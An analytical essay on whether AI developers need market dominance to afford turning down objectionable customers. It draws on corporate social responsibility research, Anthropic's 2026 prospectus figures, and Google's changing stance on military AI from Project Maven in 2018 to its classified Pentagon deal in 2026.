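# Does a safety-minded AI developer need market dominance to afford ethical refusals?

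## The question and how to test it

An ethical refusal is a company's decision to turn down a profitable customer, use of its product or product launch for a stated reason of principle. AI developers face such decisions because the same model can write software for a bank and sort surveillance footage for a police force. Many developers have said in advance where they would stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Some of these frameworks name conditions under which the company will withhold a system or halt its development. Most such promises are voluntary, so they last only as long as the company is willing to bear their cost. When a customer offers money for a use the company thinks is wrong, what enables the company to refuse?

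One answer is that a developer can pay for refusals with money it has already made. The slack-resources hypothesis holds that firms act on social principles when earlier financial success has left them slack, meaning resources they can spend freely after meeting their running costs and binding commitments. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, described how slack gives a company the opportunity to invest in areas such as community relations, its employees or the environment. Their example was corporate giving at the computer makers IBM and Digital Equipment in good years. Donations are an easier case than refusals, because a firm can scale them to its budget and few people take offence at a smaller cheque. A refusal is often all or nothing, and the customer may want to retaliate.

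A stronger claim builds on this one by holding that a safety-minded AI developer needs market dominance before it can afford ethical refusals. It applies to AI an argument that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, made in 2014, that companies locked in competition cannot look beyond this month's margins. TheBlaze's *Why Does One of the World's Most Successful Entrepreneurs Believe Monopolies Are the Key to Human Progress* (2014) quotes him: "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money; non-monopolists can't." Thiel's example was Google, which had not competed in search since the early 2000s, according to Benton's *Competition Is for Losers*. The claim lends support to the frontier strategy, in which a developer builds the most advanced AI systems itself to make their development safer.

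### Four assets that "dominance" runs together

Market dominance means a market share large enough that customers have few alternatives and rivals cannot easily take the business. People who argue from dominance tend to conflate four assets: cash in hand, market share, a capability lead, and being hard for the customer to replace. A company can have any one of these without the others.

Cash lets a firm keep paying wages until it replaces a lost contract. Market share spreads the risk, since a firm with ten thousand customers loses little revenue when an average one leaves. But a firm that buys share by selling at a loss can end up with a large share and no cash.

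A capability lead is the margin by which a developer's best models outperform those of its rivals. It brings in customers, but it can shrink within months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put revenue growth at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at 45% for the third quarter of 2026. This was a slowdown for the company, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to a period when its models compared less well with others. Anthropic still had about $131 billion on hand despite its weaker lead.

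Replaceability is how easily the refused customer can get an equivalent product from someone else. Thiel defines a monopoly by replaceability rather than market share, as a company for which "no other firm can offer a close substitute". Replaceability is also the asset whose effect on a refusal is hardest to predict. A customer with other suppliers will probably go to one of them, so the refusal does the company little harm but doesn't prevent the use. A customer with nowhere else to go may come back on the company's terms, or may equally try to force the company to supply the product, because it has no other way to get it. To that extent, dominance can make refusing riskier, which complicates the case for seeking dominance in order to be able to refuse.

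### Ability and willingness

None of these assets makes a company refuse anything. Waddock and Graves wrote of an opportunity, and a firm with billions to spare may still prefer the contract. Whether a company can afford to refuse can be calculated from its finances, but its willingness depends on what the people in charge want and on who can overrule them. Shareholders or lenders may press for a different decision and use votes, funding or access as leverage.

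A company can build some willingness to refuse into its legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements don't give the company more money, but they can affect whether managers who can afford a refusal will make one. They don't guarantee it, and Mowshowitz read the same filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

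The distinction matters most when a company gives in. Outsiders see only the signed contract. The company will probably say it had no choice, while critics blame a lack of principles. Judging between these explanations requires an estimate of what refusing would have cost and what resources the company had to cover it.

### The affordability test

A refusal is affordable if slack exceeds the full cost of refusing:

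**cash + obtainable finance − committed spending > forgone profit + expected retaliation cost + rise in the cost of finance**

All six amounts cover the same period, say the next two years. Obtainable finance is what lenders and investors would provide if the company took the contract. Any damage the refusal does to the company's standing with them is counted only on the right-hand side. Committed spending is running costs and binding contracts, minus the sales income the company can count on. Retaliation cost covers losses that the refused party or its allies impose beyond the lost contract, such as a ban on other business or pressure on the company's partners. The expected cost is the size of those losses multiplied by their probability.

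Forgone profit is normally much smaller than forgone revenue, because a company that loses a contract also saves the cost of serving it. AI developers are a partial exception. If a developer has reserved computing power under a contract it cannot cancel, it saves nothing on that capacity when the customer leaves, so most of the lost revenue is lost profit. But if another buyer is waiting for the same capacity, the refusal may cost almost nothing.

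Two invented companies, Small and Large, each get an offer for a use they think is wrong. Small sells a specialised model to hospitals and expects $50 million of sales over two years. Large sells to everybody and expects $40 billion.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $40 million | $50 billion |
| Obtainable finance | $20 million | $30 billion |
| Committed spending | $30 million | $78 billion |
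| **Slack** | **$30 million** | **$2 billion** |
| Forgone revenue (share of sales) | $10 million (20%) | $2 billion (5%) |
| Forgone profit | $4 million | $1 billion |
| Expected retaliation cost | $5 million (25% chance of losing $20 million) | $2 billion (20% chance of losing $10 billion) |
| Rise in the cost of finance | $1 million | $0.5 billion |
| **Cost of refusing** | **$10 million** | **$3.5 billion** |

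Small can afford to refuse with $20 million to spare. Large falls $1.5 billion short, although it has 1,250 times the cash and the contract is a far smaller part of its sales. Large's slack would cover the forgone profit and higher financing costs, which also come to $1.5 billion, but not the added risk of retaliation. Large cannot afford to refuse if the chance of losing the $10 billion is above 5%. Small could suffer its full $20 million loss and still have $5 million left.

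Market share is not in the table. It could still matter indirectly, by making finance easier to get or retaliation less likely, but anyone who thinks dominance is needed would have to show that it has such an effect.

The test is rough in at least two ways. First, expected costs can mislead a board that fears ruin. Such a board will look at the worst case, which for Large is a cost of $11.5 billion against $2 billion of slack. Second, an "unaffordable" refusal is still possible for a company that is ready to cut its plans, break other commitments or sell itself.

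### Why a rich AI developer may have little slack

Large has real counterparts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how developers spend this money before they know what a model will earn, then spend again on its successor. Sales from existing models may not cover these bills when they fall due, so developers turn to investors, lenders and cloud companies for the difference.

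Anthropic's accounts show how this affects its slack. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, 70% of which it cannot cancel. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, while Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. These totals are about four to six and a half times Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

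That gap does not mean the company is insolvent, since the payments stretch into future years and operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But the company's ability to meet its commitments depends on future sales. Kahn noted that its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and the prospectus says that Anthropic must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes. The company also depends on investors. A funding round in May brought in $65 billion, and the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Much of the financial slack of a developer in this position comes from money it can raise, and a costly refusal could change how much investors will provide.

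Even Google, Thiel's model of a company free to think about things other than money, now spends close to its limits. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) reports that Google planned $185 billion of capital spending on AI for 2026, after a 2025 cash flow of $165 billion, and so came under pressure to borrow. But Google can still cut any of that spending it has not committed to by contract, so the test should subtract only the committed part. A company that says it lacks money because of its own discretionary plans has chosen to put those plans first.

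### What would count against the hypothesis

Suppose a company promises not to sell tracking software to any police force, and a police force then offers to buy some. The commitment is *held* if the company keeps it as stated, *narrowed* if the company keeps a weaker form of it, such as by banning only the live tracking of individuals, and *dropped* if the company abandons it. Each verdict needs a date, because a company can keep a promise for years and then suddenly abandon it. A promise that nobody has offered money to break has not been tested, so its survival is very weak evidence.

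If poor firms refuse, slack is not necessary for an ethical refusal, and if rich firms give in, it is not sufficient. "Poor" and "rich" refer here to slack, and headlines about a company's valuation or cash pile are a bad guide to that. If Small refuses, that disproves the claim that a company needs dominance but not the slack-resources hypothesis, because Small had slack. A refusal would count against the hypothesis only if the firm failed the affordability test. Likewise, Large giving in would not count against the hypothesis, which predicts it.

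The slack-resources hypothesis describes a tendency, so a handful of exceptions would not refute it. The claim that a careful developer *needs* dominance is a rule, and it would be refuted by one well-documented case of a company without dominance that refused, kept its commitment, and survived. How often such companies manage this is a separate question, and a more useful one for anyone running a company.

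Comparing real cases requires five facts about each: the company's cash position, its market or technical lead, who controlled it, what share of revenue the refusal cost, and whether the commitment held. The cost has to be measured in forgone revenue rather than forgone profit because companies seldom publish the margin on a single contract. Total revenue can also be uncertain, since young companies often announce only run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. This can differ considerably from actual annual revenue when growth changes.

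Better figures would not solve two problems. First, a rich and principled company may owe some of its wealth to its principles. Waddock and Graves found that good financial results were associated with better social conduct afterwards, but also that good conduct was associated with better results afterwards. Second, refusals by famous companies are overrepresented in the record because they make the news. A start-up that turned down its only large customer and closed six months later may leave no trace, and neither may a company that quietly said yes.

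## What studies of ordinary companies show about money and principle

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared companies' profits with their social performance, meaning how well they treat employees, customers, local communities and the environment. According to the slack-resources hypothesis, social performance should improve after a company earns good profits. It usually does, but only a little, and much of the evidence also fits other explanations. There is less research on market power, and some of it suggests that companies behave better when they face more competition.

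### Profits one year, ratings the next

Waddock and Graves studied 469 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They took ratings of the companies' social performance from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD), a research firm that advised ethically minded investors. For 1990, KLD scored each company from −2 (a major concern) to +2 (a major strength) on employee relations, products, community relations, the environment, and the treatment of women and minorities. It also scored military contracts, nuclear power and business in South Africa, but the best possible score in these three areas was 0. Waddock and Graves averaged the eight scores, using weights based on the judgments of three experts. Employee relations got the largest weight, at 16.8%, and military contracts got 8.6%.

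They then compared the 1990 ratings with profits in 1989, to see whether money came before good conduct, and with profits in 1991, to see whether it came after. Both comparisons adjusted for each company's size, debt and industry. The industry adjustment matters because refiners and chemical makers scored worse on average than banks and shops, which pollute less.

Companies with a higher return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns) in 1989 had better ratings in 1990, and the link was too strong to attribute to chance. The evidence was weaker for profit as a share of sales, and weaker still for profit as a share of shareholders' equity. But even the strongest link was small. If one company's return on assets was 5.8 percentage points (one standard deviation in this sample) above another's, its expected rating was about 0.07 points higher, on ratings that ran from about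 −1.2 to 1.1. Return on assets alone explains less than 2% of the differences in companies' ratings.

Waddock and Graves measured company size by sales, assets and number of employees, and none of these made a detectable difference to a company's rating. All the companies were large, and a large company doesn't necessarily dominate its market, since it may have equally large rivals. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that companies become more principled as they grow.

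Companies with higher ratings in 1990 also tended to have higher profits in 1991. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a return on assets about 0.85 percentage points higher, in a sample where the average return was 5.5%. Waddock and Graves called their explanation "good management". Managers who treat people well may raise profits by getting better work from their staff, keeping more customers and paying fewer fines. If higher profits also help pay for treating people well, each could increase the other, which they called a "virtuous circle". They also allowed that some managers might be posturing and doing just enough to avoid bad publicity.

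A one-year lag can't show whether profits or ratings came first, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable and ratings probably change slowly. If well-run companies had higher profits and better ratings every year, and neither caused the other, a researcher would still find the same links in both directions. Waddock and Graves did not adjust for a company's earlier rating when they tested the effect of profit, or for its earlier profit when they tested the effect of ratings. They suggested that later researchers control for the quality of management.

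### Does the money come first?

Adding more studies of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Corporate social and financial performance*, a meta-analysis by Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), combined the results of 52 studies from 1972 to 1997, with 33,878 observations in total. The overall correlation between social and financial performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.36 after corrections, according to TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008), compared with the uncorrected 0.13 that Waddock and Graves found between 1989 return on assets and 1990 ratings.

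Part of the difference may come from how researchers measured good conduct. Orlitzky and colleagues found stronger links in studies that used companies' reputations. But people may think well of a company because it makes money, so a reputation survey may partly measure profit. The results also varied by type of journal. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) reanalyzed the same 33,878 observations and found an average correlation of 0.22 in economics, finance and accounting journals, against 0.49 in journals on business and society. Both figures are positive, so the link is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and whether good conduct leads to profit or profit leads to good conduct is a separate question.

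Whether money leads to good conduct or the other way round matters a great deal for refusals. If good conduct pays for itself, a company does not need spare money to afford it, because it can borrow for a better pension scheme just as it would for a new factory. Melo (2012), in *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, argued that the two theories are not fully compatible for this sort of reason. Spare money matters most for conduct that never earns back its cost, and many ethical refusals look like that when the company makes them.

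Melo tested the hypothesis on 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007, using market value added, the amount by which a company's market value exceeds the money invested in it. Companies with more of it later had better social performance in products, community relations, the environment, employee relations and workforce diversity, though Melo found that they assigned resources to each area separately. So a company with money to spare might improve its parental leave without changing which customers it accepts. Market value added is also a poor measure of slack, since a high share price is not cash and may fall when the company turns business away.

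A better test looks at companies that gain money for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Rusinova and Wernicke (2016) used the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that American companies brought home. This gave companies with large profits abroad access to more cash. Rusinova and Wernicke concluded that a company's finances affect how much it invests in social responsibility. This is stronger evidence for the slack-resources hypothesis than a correlation, because good management cannot easily explain why social spending would respond to a change in tax law. However, the companies that gained most were presumably established multinationals, so the size of the effect may be different for a start-up.

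The effect of extra money may not last, either. In *It is merely a matter of time*, Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber (2019) collected 893 estimates from 142 studies of environmental performance and sorted them by the delay between cause and supposed effect. Their figures are correlations that hold other factors constant, and they treated anything above 0.10 as large enough to matter.

| Delay | Money first, then environmental performance | Environmental performance first, then money |
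|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Two years | −0.058 (not significant) | 0.110 |
| Three years | 0.055 (not significant) | 0.158 |
| Five years | no estimate | 0.117 |

Hang and colleagues read the left-hand column as a sign that companies spend windfalls on one-off projects. In the right-hand column, good conduct takes about two years to pay off financially. The slack effect only just clears the 0.10 threshold, and even that estimate may be too high, because low results were slightly underrepresented among the money-first estimates. Some researchers may have left low results unpublished, or the gap may be an accident of the small number of estimates. If the pattern holds for refusals, a rich year would help an AI developer promise never to sell to a certain kind of customer, but would do little to help it turn that customer down in bad years.

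Companies without spare money may also be unable to enter Waddock and Graves's virtuous circle. Lin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Does corporate social responsibility lead to improved firm performance?*, followed 100 companies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired American firms between 2007 and 2016. They found no overall effect of social responsibility on financial performance, but a positive one among companies with financial slack. This finding differs from the slack-resources hypothesis, which concerns who practises good conduct rather than who profits from it. It would still favour rich companies, because if only they earn a return on their principles, poorer ones must bear the cost without one. The sample is narrow, though, because every company in it already had an excellent reputation.

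### Managers with money to spare

The slack-resources hypothesis assumes that managers who have spare money will use some of it to do good. In 1997, Preston and O'Bannon proposed the opposite, that social performance falls when profits rise. Hang and colleagues set out this "managerial opportunism" argument. Managers have their own aims, and companies often tie their pay to short-term profits or the share price. In a good year, a manager can cut social spending to increase profits and their own bonus even more. In a bad year, the manager has no bonus to protect and may spend more on good works to distract from the results.

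The evidence for the opportunism argument is mixed. Hang and colleagues expected the harm from good years to appear after a long delay. Their two-year figure is negative, but too close to zero to count as support. Shahzad, Mousa and Sharfman (2016), in *The implications of slack heterogeneity for the slack-resources and corporate social performance*, came closer to confirming the argument. They separated financial slack from slack in human resources and in innovation, and followed public companies in the United States over time. Companies with more slack in finances or innovation had worse social performance, while those with more slack in human resources had better. They took the financial result as support for agency theory, which holds that managers left to themselves will serve their own interests at the owners' expense.

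This contradicts Melo, who also studied American companies, but the different measures they used may fully explain the disagreement. Melo used market value added, which reflects how highly investors value a company, while Shahzad and colleagues tried to measure the resources a company was not using. A company can be valuable because its managers invest well, whereas idle cash can mean that managers do not know what to do with it. Unused resources are closer to what "slack" ought to mean, so the negative result deserves some weight.

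Market conditions may also determine whether managers with more freedom act as "good citizens" or serve themselves. *In Good Times but Not in Bad* (2016) examined 806 American public companies from 2005 to 2009 to test whether attention to employees, customers and other affected groups still led to better financial results when managers had more latitude. Managers in growing markets tended to use that latitude well, but in complex and uncertain markets it weakened the link between such attention and financial results. Frontier AI is both fast-growing and very uncertain, so these results do not give a clear prediction for it.

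If the opportunism argument applies to refusals, what managers gain by accepting a contract matters more than how much money the company has. A chief executive whose shares rise in value with each big customer has a personal reason to accept, even when the company has plenty of money. The same executive might refuse if the owners had tied pay to something other than the share price.

### Does competition make companies worse?

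Thiel's case for monopoly has respectable support in economics. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has caused. For example, the owner of a shoe factory may prefer not to hire children. If a rival hires them and uses the savings to lower its prices, the owner has to match those prices and earns less. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as a "normal good", something people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls. The owner, though no greedier than before, is therefore less willing to pay for an adult workforce and, if margins were already thin, may have to choose between hiring children and closing.

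Companies that earn more than they need to stay in business can better afford to act ethically, on this argument. Shleifer's example was Nike, whose famous name brings in extra profit, so protesters have some chance of persuading it not to use child labour. "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical," he wrote. But he did not think wealth would protect ethical conduct for long. American universities use profits from sport, commercial research and online courses to help them compete for staff and students. Shleifer expected that even the richest private universities could only delay the spread of these activities.

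A university that declines commercial ventures is the best parallel to an ethical refusal among Shleifer's examples. It gives up revenue, as a company does when it declines a customer, whereas hiring children cuts a company's costs. Like universities, leading AI developers compete for scarce researchers, and they also compete for computing power. If Shleifer is right about universities, a developer with billions in the bank could still feel that it cannot afford to let a rival have the money.

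Shleifer proposed a mechanism and illustrated it with examples, but did not test it statistically. He also thought that competition would improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour. That long-run improvement would be of very little help to a company that has to get through the next two years.

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, expected competition to have the opposite effect even in the short run. An American manufacturer facing cheap imports probably cannot win on price, but it has closer ties to American customers and workers than a foreign rival has. It can compete by treating both groups better, which strengthens those ties.

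Earlier researchers had linked competition to better social ratings. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), for instance, compared industries by how far a few large firms dominated them. Flammer pointed out that such comparisons can mislead. A chief executive who thinks long term may both care about social responsibility and prefer a less competitive industry, and an established company may use socially responsible projects to keep rivals out. She therefore studied changes in competition that companies had not chosen, using 34 large cuts in American import tariffs from 1992 onwards. She matched 254 companies in the affected industries with similar companies in related industries that had no such cut, then compared how the two groups' KLD ratings changed.

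Ratings rose more at the companies that had lost tariff protection. The effect was stronger among companies that sell to consumers, who watch a company's conduct more closely than business customers do. The improvements mainly benefited customers and employees, and did less for the environment or society at large, as one would expect if companies were using good conduct to compete.

Flammer's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company needs dominance to behave well, but it does not refute Shleifer. The average cut took tariffs from 2.6% to 1.3%, so imports became only slightly cheaper, and most of the companies in the KLD data were large or mid-sized. They had a reason to appeal to customers and the money to do it, while Shleifer's factory owner has no money left. Competition may improve conduct when it is moderate but ruin it when companies are desperate. Flammer could not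 check whether companies behaved worse when competition eased, because large tariff increases were too rare.

The two also disagree about buyers. Shleifer thought most people want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them, while Flammer's companies could gain from good conduct only if enough customers cared. Evidence from other countries suggests that how much customers care varies from place to place. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that, among about 1,800 companies in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015, companies did more for social responsibility where governments tightened competition law. It reports a stronger effect in countries whose social norms put more weight on treating others fairly and protecting the environment. But in China, *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*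 found companies facing more competition had worse environmental records. Its explanation is that Chinese companies largely could not escape competition by being greener than their rivals.

### Why the evidence transfers only partly to refusals

Most of these studies rely on ratings, which mostly record spending and policies and capture refusals badly. In the KLD data that Waddock and Graves used, for example, more than $10 million of weapons-related contracts counted as a major concern and gave a company a score of −2. A company with $500 million of such contracts would still score −2 if it turned down another $100 million on principle. A company that had just refused a lucrative contract to stay out of the weapons business scored 0, the same as any company that had never been in it.

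Even a complete withdrawal from military contracts, a move from −2 to 0, would have raised a company's overall rating by only 0.17 points under Waddock and Graves's weights. The company could gain almost exactly as much by moving up one step on employee relations, perhaps through better retirement benefits. Flammer's index does not measure refusals at all. She added up only KLD's strengths, because researchers had found that combining strengths and concerns gives an unreliable measure. KLD's scheme, as Waddock and Graves described it, gave no strengths for avoiding military work.

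None of these studies measures anything like retaliation by a refused customer, so they may understate what principles cost a company with powerful customers. But a refusal can offset some of that cost if it helps the company recruit staff or win customers who share its view. Flammer's results suggest that this will work best where buyers care about a company's conduct and can choose between suppliers.

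The companies studied also don't much resemble AI developers. Researchers have mainly studied large listed companies, because these have published accounts and ratings. Such companies can usually pay for a social programme out of profits. An AI start-up may have no profits and depend on money from its last funding round, so its investors have to accept a refusal before it has any effect on profit. Most results are averages, which cannot show that a poor company is unable to refuse.

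When a company refuses a customer, a rival may take the contract instead. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, modelled suppliers who care about the consequences of what they sell and who can tell themselves that "if I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, strong competition does not change the behaviour of profitable suppliers. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits, which Dewatripont and Tirole thought might need protection in the market. An AI developer that turns down work its rivals are happy to do is probably closer to those suppliers than to the average firm, so it has some reason to want shelter from competition. Its own market power could provide that shelter, but so could a law that bans the same work for everyone.

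## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google had money to spare throughout this period, so wealth alone cannot explain why its decisions about military AI changed. In 2018 it let a Pentagon contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to supply its AI for classified military work with no right to veto lawful uses.

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

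Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage, which helps analysts pick out targets. Google won part of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and kept it quiet until journalists reported it in March 2018. Within three months, according to The Intercept (2018), nearly a dozen employees had resigned and several thousand had signed a letter urging Google to stay out of "the business of war". Over 700 academics wrote separately to ask Google to end the contract.

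On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would finish the 18-month contract, which ran to March 2019, but would not renew it. Later that month Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out four kinds of application: AI likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

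The pledge fell short of what the protesters had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The word "principal" also allowed Google to provide general-purpose tools that a customer might use for targeting, among other things. Google relied on this exception within a year. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company.

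### What Google gave up

Greene had told employees that Maven was "only" a $9 million contract. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted a message from Google's defence sales team that put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months. The team expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year, but did not say how much of that would go to Google. It also called Maven "directly related" to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to build the Pentagon's cloud-computing system.

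Google dropped out of the JEDI competition in October 2018, four days before bids were due. Its parent company reported revenue of $136.8 billion for that year (Alphabet, 2019), so all this work was worth little to it by comparison.

| Work given up | Value per year | Share of Alphabet's 2018 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, as signed | $10 million | 0.007% |
| Maven, if all the expected spending went to Google | $250 million | 0.18% |
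| JEDI, if Google had won it | $1 billion | 0.73% |

Alphabet's whole share of the original Maven contract was $15 million, less than it took in every hour in 2018. At the end of that year it had $109.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, about twice its total liabilities. Its operations had generated $48 billion in cash over the year, nearly double what it spent on property and equipment. Alphabet could afford to refuse unless the Pentagon retaliated on an enormous scale, which it doesn't seem to have done. There was some anger in Washington, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met senior defence officials to calm it.

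Google's withdrawal from the JEDI contract is weak evidence that it acted on principle, because it also had a practical reason to withdraw. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said that it "couldn't be assured" the work would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract went beyond its government security certifications. It also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had split the contract among several suppliers, so it did not object to military cloud work as such.

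Google was also unlikely to win. Its AI was among the most advanced in the world, but it trailed Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. Firstpost reported that Google was provisionally certified only for data needing "moderate" security. Both rivals had higher clearance. Competitors thought the Pentagon had written its requirements to fit Amazon. If Google had a one-in-twenty chance, it gave up an expected $50 million a year, or 0.04% of its revenue. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reported that some people asked how the AI Principles could rule out JEDI while Google was still working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

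### The end of the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, its head of AI, and James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as widespread as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had since published standards companies could follow. They also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

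The revised principles still commit Google to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weighing benefits against risks. Google also promised to weigh benefits in 2018, but at that time it excluded weapons however large the benefits. Under the new text, it can approve a weapons project if it thinks the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about its policies on weapons and surveillance for *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

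Critics thought Google had broken a promise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague wording had replaced firm commitments. Olson wrote in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* that the company's "Don't Be Evil" era was "well and truly dead".

Google's case is stronger for military work in general than for dropping this pledge. If democracies should lead in AI, Google has a reason to help democratic governments, but its 2018 principles already allowed it to help them in many ways. To justify dropping the pledge, Hassabis and Manyika needed to argue that democracies would fall behind without Google's help on weapons or surveillance, but they mentioned neither.

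Their argument about general-purpose technology is stronger. The same model can summarise a supply report or a list of targets, and its maker may not be able to see which. Greene made much the same point in 2018, when she conceded that Google could not control the military's "downstream use" of its technology. But a supplier that cannot see how its customer uses a model has more reason to want limits it can enforce.

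### What Google agreed to in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, five months after the revision, the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for military use. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million on each contract (CDAO, 2025), but it may spend far less. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists Google's agreement at just under $2 million, which is probably the amount the Pentagon committed at first.

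The contract papers became public after a lawsuit, in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026). All four companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google had also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on "responsible AI". Google Cloud also announced work further from combat, a $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies. The 2018 principles would probably have allowed that contract.

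The larger step came on 27 April 2026, when Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official and Google both confirmed the deal. The government gets access through an API, which lets its own software send requests to Google's models. The government may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had already made deals for classified work.

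The full contract is secret, so what is known of its other terms comes from leaks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the two sides agreed the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no veto over how the government uses it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safety feature in the models that stops the government from doing something lawful.

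Google told reporters it remained committed to a "consensus" against those two uses. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, dismissed this as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The leaked terms support Turner's view. The word "lawful" also adds little protection, at least against surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance.

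Google was also quick to supply the military with AI for everyday use. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, to offer their products on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). Google's Gemini models were already on the portal when OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

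### A weaker protest

Employees objected again in 2026, but in smaller numbers. More than 560 had published a letter against the classified deal hours before the news broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and a week later Nolan put the total at around a thousand. Several thousand had signed in 2018, when the company started the year with about 80,000 employees. A thousand people would be about 1% of Alphabet's workforce at the end of 2018, and a smaller share of its larger workforce in 2026.

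Some people did leave. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a director resigned in June and accused management of having lost its "moral compass". Turner had left by July. In October, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She objected to the Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, an older contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026) also covered the departures.

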